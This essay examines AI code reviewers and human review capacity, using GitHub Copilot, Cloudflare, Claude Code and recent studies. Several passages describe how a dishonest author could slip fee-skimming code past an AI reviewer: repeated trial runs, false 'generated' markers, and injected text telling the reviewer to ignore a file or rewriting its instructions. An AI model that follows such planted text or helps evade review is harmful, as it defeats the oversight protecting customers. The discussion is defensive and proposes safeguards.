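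A wrong approval can do more harm because it counts towards the approvals a branch requires. Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators allow Copilot to give such approvals. Cursor, another AI coding tool, offers Approval Agents, which approve pull requests that meet a company's criteria and send the rest to people, according to the copy of Cursor's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Cursor warns that these agents do not replace a full code review, but on a branch that requires one approval, an agent's could be the only one a change gets.

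An AI can also have indirect power to approve changes, by deciding which ones need human approval. On the Claude Code team, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) reads each change and rates its risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval if they pass the automatic reviews, medium-risk changes need one, and high-risk changes need two. A second classifier can still require human approval for a change rated low-risk. Anthropic also lets teams approve their own project's security review if Claude rates the launch's risk as low enough. A low rating removes the need for a second person, even though no AI has formally approved anything. Someone who could make the fee skim look low-risk would only need to get it past the automatic checks.

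GitHub's Agent Merge comes closest to the fourth power. GitHub released a preview in the code editor VS Code at the end of August 2026. This version prepares a pull request for merging by dealing with reviewers' feedback, failed checks and merge conflicts. Xebia, a consultancy, describes a version in the Copilot app that pushes its fixes automatically before merging.

Letting an agent merge a change adds little risk if the branch still requires approval. The fixes it makes so that the branch can merge are riskier, because they are new code written after the review. For example, if a colleague has edited the same line of a refund calculation, the agent has to choose between the two versions. The setting that cancels approvals when the diff changes would send that choice back to a reviewer, but if the reviewer is also an AI, the two agents could decide without a person.

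### Copilot's approval of Copilot's code

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count towards the branch's required approvals unless administrators have turned on Copilot approvals, which are off by default. An enterprise or organisation can forbid Copilot approvals everywhere, and repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, and the author can then ask for another review.

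GitHub did not say in its announcement whether Copilot may approve changes that Copilot wrote, and it listed no exception for them. The agent that writes code cannot approve its own pull requests, but the reviewer is a separate feature. GitHub says the reviewer now gives the agent's pull requests the same full automatic review as people's, after previously giving them a limited one.

If Copilot's approval does count there, one developer could ask Copilot for a change, get its approval and merge the change without anyone else, on any branch that requires one approval. GitHub's requester rule calls for "another reviewer" and does not specify a human, so it would exclude approval by the developer, who might have read the code, but allow approval by Copilot, which wrote it. An administrator can test this in an unimportant repository and, in the meantime, keep Copilot from approving the fee and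 refund code.

Copilot's approvals can weaken review of human-written changes too. If Copilot refuses a change and the branch still requires only one approval, the author can ask a colleague instead. In the earlier example, 64 of 100 defective changes got through when either of two reviewers could approve them, compared with 40 with a single reviewer and 16 when both had to approve. Turning on Copilot approvals without requiring more approvals therefore makes review laxer, however good Copilot is, unless colleagues would have passed everything that Copilot passes.

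### Cloudflare's reviewers

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects websites' traffic, lets its AI reviewers approve changes and block merges. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven agents that each examine one aspect of a change, such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings and discards those it judges speculative. It then approves the change if there are only minor suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to live systems. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any earlier approval. It blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem.

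In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Human reviewers can force an approval, whatever the AI found, by commenting "break glass". They did this 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests.

Cloudflare is proudest of that last figure, which suggests that the system seldom got in people's way. But the figure would also be low if the agents approved nearly everything, and Cloudflare deliberately biased them towards approval. The number of approved changes that later caused problems would be more informative. Cloudflare says that the system does not replace human review. The agents often lack information about why a system is designed as it is, can't confirm that every program affected by a change has been updated, and struggle with faults that depend on timing.

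Some of the ways the system reduces reviewing would also help a dishonest author. A change of 10 lines or fewer normally gets only the coordinator and one general reviewer, unless a file path sounds related to security. A one-line change that skims money in a file of fee calculations would probably never reach the security specialist. The system also skips most files marked as generated by a program, and an author could type that marker at the top of a handwritten file. This resembles SLSA's example of the malicious program named help.md, in which the author also chose the label that exempted the change.

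### What makes an AI reviewer independent

An agent that checks its own work in the same session still has the reasoning that led to the mistake in its context. If it wrongly concluded that the contract requires rounding half a cent up on refunds, it will check the code against that conclusion. A reviewer in a fresh session sees only the diff and the documents it is given, so the earlier reasoning doesn't influence it. Claude Code engineers routinely have a second agent review the diff this way before they open a pull request. The second agent may still misread the contract as the first did, since both learned from the same training data.

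Giving reviewers separate instructions can make them less likely to miss the same problems, even when they use the same model. Cloudflare tells its security agent to report problems that someone could exploit and ignore theoretical ones, and assigns other subjects to other agents. At the payment company, one reviewer could work through the contract's refund clause with sample amounts. This fails if the requester writes the instructions and includes their own misreading, such as telling the reviewer to confirm that half a cent rounds up.

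Using a different model, or one from a different supplier, should help with mistakes that come from training. But models from different companies still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would produce. For another 349 models and a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

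Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, after adjustment for accuracy and other features. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity. If the pattern has continued, today's best models from two different suppliers may be less independent than they appear.

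Kim and colleagues tested models on exam questions rather than diffs. Their 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The correlation r in the earlier formula instead describes whether two reviewers miss the same defects. The 60% figure is still close to what matters when one AI checks another's code, because a reviewer that would have written the same wrong line is unlikely to flag it.

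This also partly explains why models are lenient towards related models. Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were different. If a company saves money by having a weak model review a strong one's code, the reviewer may therefore approve mistakes that both models make and object to correct code.

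GitHub's Rubber Duck feature has a model from one supplier criticise the work of a model from another. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checks an agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude models after it drafts a plan, after it finishes complex code, and before it runs new tests. In one case GPT-5.4 flagged a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which would have dropped three of four search categories without an error message. On a programming benchmark, adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet closed about three quarters of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus.

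The gain might come from GPT-5.4's different training, from its greater ability, or from a second look. A test at the delivery company DoorDash suggests that a second look can help a lot even when both models come from the same supplier. One Claude model examined each of 105 cases before another reviewed it, and together they made 504 valid findings. GPT 5.5 made 164 in a single pass, at much lower cost. The two setups differed in both the models and the number of passes, so this comparison can't separate the causes either.

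A developer who wants to hide code that skims fees can get it past an AI reviewer from any supplier if they control the reviewer, whether by writing its instructions or by running it repeatedly until it approves. At Cloudflare, developers can run the same agents with the same prompts on their own laptops before opening a merge request. This helps honest developers catch mistakes sooner, but it also lets a dishonest one test ways of hiding the code. If the AI would flag nine out of ten disguised versions, a developer who tries 20 has about an 88% chance of finding one that it passes. Approaching 20 colleagues would be far riskier, because any of them might report the attempt. To keep that deterrent, the company would need to log the private runs and send suspicious findings to someone other than the author.

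### What a second model added on ReviewBench

GitHub has measured what a second model adds to code review. Its test, introduced in October in *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), uses 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories. GitHub compiled a list of known issues from the findings of human reviewers, analysis tools and AI models, and from corrections developers made later (Help Net Security, *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, 2026). An AI reviewer's main score is the share of these issues it finds. The list omits defects that nobody noticed, so the scores probably overstate the share of all defects that a reviewer would catch.

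In November 2026, GitHub reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs on a budget of $3 per review, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*. The best setup using only one model caught 61.3% on the same budget, so the pair missed about an eighth fewer critical bugs.

Because the budget is fixed, this measures the practical gain from using two models, but not how far their errors overlap. The pair had to share the $3, while a single model could use all of it for a longer review or several runs. Estimating the correlation between their misses would also require knowing what each model caught with its share of the money. A joint result of 66.2% would imply a correlation of about 0.35 if each model caught 50% with its share, but almost none if each caught 42%. For a company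 with a fixed budget, the practical gain is the more useful number.

GitHub used these experiments to design three levels of Copilot review.

| Level | Reviewers | How Copilot combines the findings | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | By vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer checks them | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
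| Max | 8, using three models | Another AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

GitHub tested the Max level on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, but it tested the other two levels on 1.4 million pull requests that included work from outside the two companies. Small differences between the levels may therefore not mean much. Even Max missed about a third of the issues.

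Voting reduces false alarms, but it discards a real bug that only one reviewer noticed. If each of four reviewers has an independent 50% chance of noticing a bug, at least one will notice it 94% of the time, but at least two will notice it only 69% of the time. Voting also works badly when models share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was sometimes outvoted.

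Someone can often test a finding about code, which is an advantage over legal questions. If one reviewer out of eight reports that a refund of 10.5 cents comes out wrong, running the program with that amount and comparing the result with the contract will settle the matter. This makes it sensible to collect and check every finding, as Balanced and Max do, though their checker is another model that may share the reviewers' blind spots.

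### Review agents on real pull requests

Benchmarks don't measure what happens after an AI comments. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 GitHub pull requests that AI agents had written. Some had received comments but no formal decision. Among these, projects merged 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on, and closed 22% without merging. They merged 45.2% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, and closed 35% without merging.

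Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review agents cannot effectively replace human reviewers. They may be right, but a merge rate is weak evidence for this. A reviewer can lower the rate by correctly finding serious faults, or raise it by approving everything. Maintainers also tend to comment on changes they want, so a pull request with only automatic comments may not have interested anyone. The project would then have closed it whatever the agents wrote.

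The researchers also looked at the comments on the 98 closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed. They counted a comment as useful if it contained words connected with problems such as crashes, security flaws or poor performance. In 60% of these pull requests, at most about 30% of the comments were useful by this measure, and Copilot's average was just under 20%. Chowdhury and colleagues took this as a sign that unhelpful comments contribute to abandonment, but they did not calculate the same figure for merged pull requests, where the comments may have been no better. They also cite a larger analysis in which developers acted on 60% of people's comments and 0.9% to 19.2% of agents' comments, depending on the agent. This is more direct evidence that developers found the agents less useful, though they may also have felt freer to ignore a program than a colleague.

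No agent in the study approved a pull request on its own, so the study can't show what happens when an agent's approval counts.

### When several agents share the work

If one AI reviewer misses a third of the known issues, adding more agents may not help, because each may leave a problem to the others, as two human reviewers can. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same programming task either to one agent or to a team of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers).

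In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

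Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help in any of the three arrangements the researchers tried: a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. Telling the reviewers in each arrangement to consider the safety of the whole system was no more reliable.

Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest that teams did worse because their agents less often ran the finished program on real data, and so less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. The evidence is limited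 because the transcripts were labelled by another AI model that had access to each run's outcome, the link was much weaker in the news task, and all the agents were Claude models.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and made one of the programmers responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to edit any file. Giving an agent that permission works against the separation of duties, because the agent would be reviewing its own corrections.

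A company could try to keep the benefit without combining the roles by making one review agent responsible for the whole refund process, from the customer's request to the accounting entry. The agent would have to run the process on realistic cases, and it could block the change but not edit it. The researchers did not test this version, but it does address a weakness of dividing review among specialists, where neither the security reviewer nor the performance reviewer is responsible for catching a misread contract.

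### Whether an AI's approval should count

Speed is the simplest argument for counting an AI's approval. An author who gets a decision in four minutes still remembers the change and can correct it at once. An AI also reads the thousandth routine update as fully as the first, unlike the nurses who stopped checking a dose that had been right on Wednesday. It has no reason to trade unread approvals with a friend, so it has little to gain from the kind of collusion Tirole describes.

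Anthropic also argues that AI review is more consistent, because human review gets worse when reviewers are busy, whereas every pull request can get the same set of AI passes. But the findings can differ each time those passes are run. On one internal pull request at Anthropic, review and correction went through more than 50 rounds in a night. About 59% of the places that the AI reviewer kept flagging contained code that had been there since the first round, so it had been finding old bugs a few at a time. Approval after any one of those rounds would have meant only that the latest pass had found nothing more. After Anthropic changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of pull requests needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Reviews now finish sooner, but these figures do not show whether they find more bugs.

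Authors can also influence what an AI reviewer reads. A description or code comment can contain text addressed to the reviewer, such as an instruction to ignore one file. Cloudflare removes tags that could make such text look like part of its own prompt, but no filter can recognise every misleading sentence. Copilot's reviewer takes a project's custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, which GitHub says makes them easier to test. An author could therefore rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the pull request under review. If Copilot's approval counts towards merging, a person should have to approve any edit to those instructions, and the reviewer should use the version on the protected branch.

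The card industry's standard accepts automated review but requires management to approve each change, and SLSA's two-party review requires two humans, so under both a person is accountable for the decision. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026), GitHub vice president Marcelo Oliveira said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what to merge. That division is clear when someone at the customer reads the fix, but when Copilot writes the fix and gives the only approval, the customer's only decision may have been an administrator turning on a setting months earlier.

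The Claude Code team has a rule, "you land it, you own it", under which whoever merges a small or medium-sized change normally repairs any damage it causes. This gives the person merging a good reason to be careful. But that person is often the one who requested the change, so the rule doesn't ensure that a second person is involved.

An AI's power to block is easier to justify, as long as the author cannot dismiss its findings alone. At Cloudflare, the AI treats a finding as resolved if a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged". The payment company could require a colleague to agree before anyone dismisses a serious finding in the fee code. It could let the AI alone approve corrections to help pages, where a mistake does little harm, and require both the AI and a person who knows the contracts to approve changes to refunds.

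## How much agent-written code people can review

A rule that a person must approve every change to the refund code works only if that person has time to read the changes. A hypothetical team of ten engineers who each review code for five hours a week, at 300 lines an hour, can read 15,000 lines a week. If their agents produce 60,000, the engineers have to read four times as fast, leave three quarters of the code unread, or limit what the agents submit.

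Reading faster is unlikely to help, because 300 lines an hour is already twice the pace Fagan planned for inspection meetings, and at 1,200 lines an hour an engineer would have three seconds for each line. Reviewing for longer would mean each engineer spending 20 hours a week on it. If they change nothing and still try to read every line, the backlog grows by 45,000 lines a week, and after four weeks it amounts to 12 weeks of reading.

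### One company's reviews

IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reported that at one mid-sized business software company, the share of pull requests with at least one human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review had risen from about 19% to 84%. The figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and elsewhere. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

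The company roughly reached the goal in ten months. By then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

People were reviewing more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed had fallen. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, they reviewed about 89 and skipped 11. For every 100 in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, of which people reviewed about 211 and skipped about 99. The number they reviewed had more than doubled, while the number they skipped had increased about ninefold.

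Much of the extra reviewing was light. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed near half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and to have handled the extra pull requests by approving them without comment.

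He and colleagues also compared changes by the same developer in the same month. Changes labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, which suggests that reviewers were short of time for all changes and were not choosing to review agents' code less.

The data showed no sharp drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after merging AI-authored changes. But these measures are coarse. The researchers had no data on outages or unfixed defects, and code that no one on the team understands may not cause problems until years later.

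Careful review also became slower. Among pull requests whose reviews included comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge or closure before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review.

This is one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools and a target that counted merged pull requests. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such a target would draw effort away from reviewing. A company that also set targets for review might have kept more effort there.

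### Agents' changes in public repositories

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same public repositories. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Both figures may be too low, because the researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read and approved it.

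On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of human comments steered an agent, for instance by telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Not all of the other comments evaluated the code, since the researchers put "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category as detailed criticism.

A reviewer who steers an agent may have read its code carefully. For example, one who tells the agent to round half a cent down on refunds has probably checked the contract. But that reviewer has now helped to write the change, so someone else should approve it, for the same reasons that apply to people who steer Copilot. Steering therefore takes up reviewers' time and also leaves fewer people who can review the change independently.

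For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 2,860 public repositories in which both agents and people had opened pull requests. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' changes without any human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% or so for people's changes.

Projects that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactors (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects choose what to review by how risky it seems. If so, many are probably underestimating the risk of test changes, since an agent that weakens a test makes it easier for later mistakes to pass.

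A requirement that somebody review the code is also weak when the reviewer may be the requester. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests in an average project over the whole period.

| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or requester | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
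| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author reviewed 48% of people's changes. For agents' changes, the figure is 65.5% if the requester counts as independent of the agent, and 25.4% if the requester counts as the author. The incentive argument requires the second count, because in that argument the requester and the agent are one party. By that count, agents' changes were independently reviewed about half as often as people's.

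Many public projects began by merging agents' work unchecked and then became more careful. The company moved in the opposite direction. It was already reviewing nearly everything when it tripled the amount of code to review.

### Why a merge doesn't prove a sound review

Some comparisons of agents use the share of their pull requests that projects merge. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, examined 2025 data on 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories. Projects had merged 71.5% of them overall, and the share was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Cognition's Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. All three agents have changed a great deal since, so the figures are weak evidence of which is best now.

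Merge rates show little about review, even for 2025. Duma and colleagues studied the same 33,596 pull requests and found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Since 71.5% were merged, at least 32.9% were merged without a recorded review.

Merge rates also depend on who is allowed to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in five repositories, where projects merged 41% of the agents' and 80% of the people's. When someone other than the author had approved a change, the rates were nearly equal, at 95% and 96%. Most of the gap came from changes that nobody else had approved. Projects merged 61% of these when a person had written them, usually because the author merged the change, but only 12% when an agent had written them. In one repository, 152 of 162 human pull requests were merged although someone else had approved only 17, so the higher human rate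 there mostly reflects permission to merge without another person's approval.

Differences between repositories can reverse a comparison of agents' and people's merge rates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests in which an agent's involvement was undisclosed, compared with 78.9% of people's. Within the same repository, after adjustment for size and other features, the undisclosed agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged. Undisclosed agents were evidently more common in repositories that merge most pull requests.

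### What reviewers say, and who pays

Reviewers say they treat agents' changes more strictly than human ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored changes less than human ones. If they couldn't verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. They also relied less on tests when reviewing AI-authored changes. For human changes, their most common reason for feeling they had checked enough was that tests covered the risky behaviour. For AI-authored changes, the most common reason, chosen by 55.2%, was that they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves.

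That kind of checking is slow, so a team that can read 300 lines of a colleague's code in an hour may manage fewer of an agent's. It is also hard to reconcile with the growth in silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied, though people may be describing how they review when they have time. But the company's records partly support their accounts, since AI-authored changes there received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

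*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, from the same research group and the same month, examines who bears this burden. Its sample matches the other paper's in every reported detail, so the two almost certainly describe the same survey, and their findings do not independently confirm each other. More than three quarters of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-authored ones became common. One objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The team loses a net 50 minutes on such a change, although the author's output appears to improve.

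Respondents were especially wary of AI refactors. If the automatic checks passed, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's refactor without further explanation, but only 19.7% were likely to accept an AI's. The questions' wording probably exaggerates the gap. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the 41% of agents' refactors that public projects merged without review.

### Giving reviewers less to read

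Splitting code into smaller changes, the usual first suggestion, helps people review it well but doesn't reduce the amount they have to review. Half of the survey's respondents said they put off reviewing very large AI-authored changes that nobody had broken up, and Nachuma and Zibran found that projects were less likely to merge larger ones. But if a reviewer needs three minutes to open a change and work out what it is for, dividing 60,000 lines into 1,000 changes instead of 200 adds 40 hours of work, and the invented team has only 50 hours. The total falls only if the requester also asks the agent to write less, or deletes unneeded code before anyone else sees it.

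A requester can also do some of the reviewer's work in advance by supplying evidence. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a third of the 171 usable proposals for new team rules included a request for evidence suited to the type of change, such as screenshots for a new page or a plan for reversing a change to a database. For the refund fix, the requester could attach a table of sample refunds showing the amount the contract requires and the amount the program produces. The requester already knows what the change is meant to do, so making the table takes them less time than a reviewer would spend working that out.

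However, an agent can generate the evidence too. A fluent description used to suggest that the author had thought about the change, but it no longer does. Evidence is most useful when the reviewer can check it easily, by running the program on one of the sample refunds or comparing a row of the table with the contract.

*Limits on open pull requests* directly restrict how much code is waiting for review. If each of the ten engineers may have at most 1,500 lines waiting, the queue cannot exceed the 15,000 lines the team reads in a week. A requester who has reached the limit must help finish one of their open requests or withdraw it before submitting more. Requesters therefore have to decide which of their agents' work is worth a colleague's time, which they could otherwise leave to the reviewer.

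Limiting lines of code is better than limiting pull requests, because a limit of three pull requests encourages people to submit three very large ones. Either limit puts pressure on reviewers to approve quickly so that colleagues can continue. In open-source projects, a limit per contributor stops a stranger from filling the queue with one account, but not with several. A ban on unsolicited changes, which one respondent wanted, would work in either case but would also turn away useful newcomers. A company with a target for merged pull requests will find any limit hard to accept, because the limit shows that code above it would not have been reviewed properly.

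Two thirds of respondents said they required AI-authored changes to pass automatic tests before they would start reading them. This spares people from reading code that doesn't work, but the agent usually repairs a failed change and submits it again, so people still have to review most of the 60,000 lines. Automatic checks can close a fourfold gap only if some changes that pass can skip human review, and someone has to decide which changes those are.

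### Review allotted by risk

Suppose the invented team's 60,000 lines arrive as 1,000 changes of 60 lines each, and 200 of those changes could do serious harm. If the team knows which 200 they are, it can review them all in 40 of its 50 hours, ignoring the time needed to open each change. In the other 10 hours, it can review 50 of the remaining 800.

The simplest way to decide which changes need human review is to use a list of files, like the path limits on Copilot's approvals. People who know the system write the list, so nobody has to judge each change. But a list misses danger in unexpected places. For example, refactoring a shared rounding function in a "utilities" folder could alter every fee.

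The requester knows more about the change, but also gains most from a low rating. An AI classifier, such as the one the Claude Code team uses, can read the edit itself, but may miss the same consequence that the agent missed when writing it. A sensible arrangement uses the file list to set a minimum risk level, which the classifier or the requester may raise. Lowering it requires a second person who knows the code. The system should rate the change again after every edit, and changes to the list or the classifier's instructions should count as high-risk.

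Some ratings will still be wrong. If the team's system rates a harmless change as high-risk, somebody spends 12 minutes reading it unnecessarily. Rating a dangerous change as low-risk is far worse, because the change can reach customers without anyone having read it, and the team may learn of the mistake from a complaint about refunds. The system should therefore rate doubtful changes as high-risk, even if this leads to many unnecessary reviews.

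The team also needs a way to discover the second kind of error before customers do. Suppose that each week the system wrongly rates 10 of the 200 dangerous changes as low-risk and 10 harmless ones as high-risk. The number of changes in each group stays the same, so the counts don't reveal the errors. If the team picks its 50 low-risk changes at random, it will read one of the 10 dangerous ones about every week and a half. That is too few to protect customers, but enough to show that the ratings are unreliable. When a reviewer finds one, the team should correct it, work out why it got a low rating, and find and read earlier changes that the same rule let through.

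A dishonest requester can try several versions of a change until one gets a low rating, much as they could with an AI reviewer. Having people read randomly chosen changes deters this somewhat, because someone may still read a change that was rated low.

Support for allocating review by risk comes mostly from practitioners' opinions. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help analyse a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads about code review. Many writers recommended human approval only for important changes, and some warned that requiring it for every change would cause delays. Neither this analysis nor the survey measured how often risk ratings are wrong, so an organisation that adopts them should measure this itself. It also cannot meet SLSA's Level 4, which requires two-party review of every change.

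### Whether approval has become a ritual

Some developers think human approval of agents' code is already an empty formality. One writer in that analysis predicted that once a team produces more than its reviewers can evaluate, human review "becomes performative". In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line fell.

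Reviewers may read a good change carefully and still have no comment to make. At the company in the July study, they silently approved about half of all pull requests even before its agents wrote much code. Each reviewer later approved about twice as many this way, while commenting on no more than before. That increase is stronger evidence of less careful review than the silent approvals themselves, because reviewers are unlikely to have read all the additional pull requests as closely.

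One reason to keep a named approver is accountability. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify an automated system's output. But approvers need time to verify, and naming someone who must approve 200 changes a week mainly determines in advance who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

The approver can also deter theft without reading everything. In the earlier example of a $20,000 skim, with the occasional audit still in place, theft stops paying once the approver has slightly more than an 8% chance of noticing it. An approver who notices a theft 30% of the time when reading properly needs to read only about 27% of changes properly, as long as the author can't predict which ones.

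Reading so few changes is much less effective against mistakes. A reviewer who would stop 60% of defective changes by reading all of them would stop only about 16% by reading 27%. Deterrence doesn't prevent an agent's mistakes, so those in unread changes get through. Approving most changes unread therefore keeps much of review's value against a dishonest requester but loses most of it against an agent's errors, which are likely to be far more common.

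Review loses even its deterrent effect if the author can pick an approver who never reads the code, so the company should assign approvers at random and limit how much each may approve in a day.

To test for ritual, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody in the group could explain an essential part, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop until someone could. The payment company could do this on a small scale by choosing one approved change to the fee code each month and asking its approver what happens to a refund of 10.5 cents. Nobody has yet shown that such audits improve the code, but approvers who might face that question have a reason to read a change before approving it.

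If the company cannot give its approvers enough time to prepare an answer, it would do better to mark low-risk changes as "released without human review" than to collect approvals for them. An engineer investigating a wrong refund could then start with the code that nobody had read.
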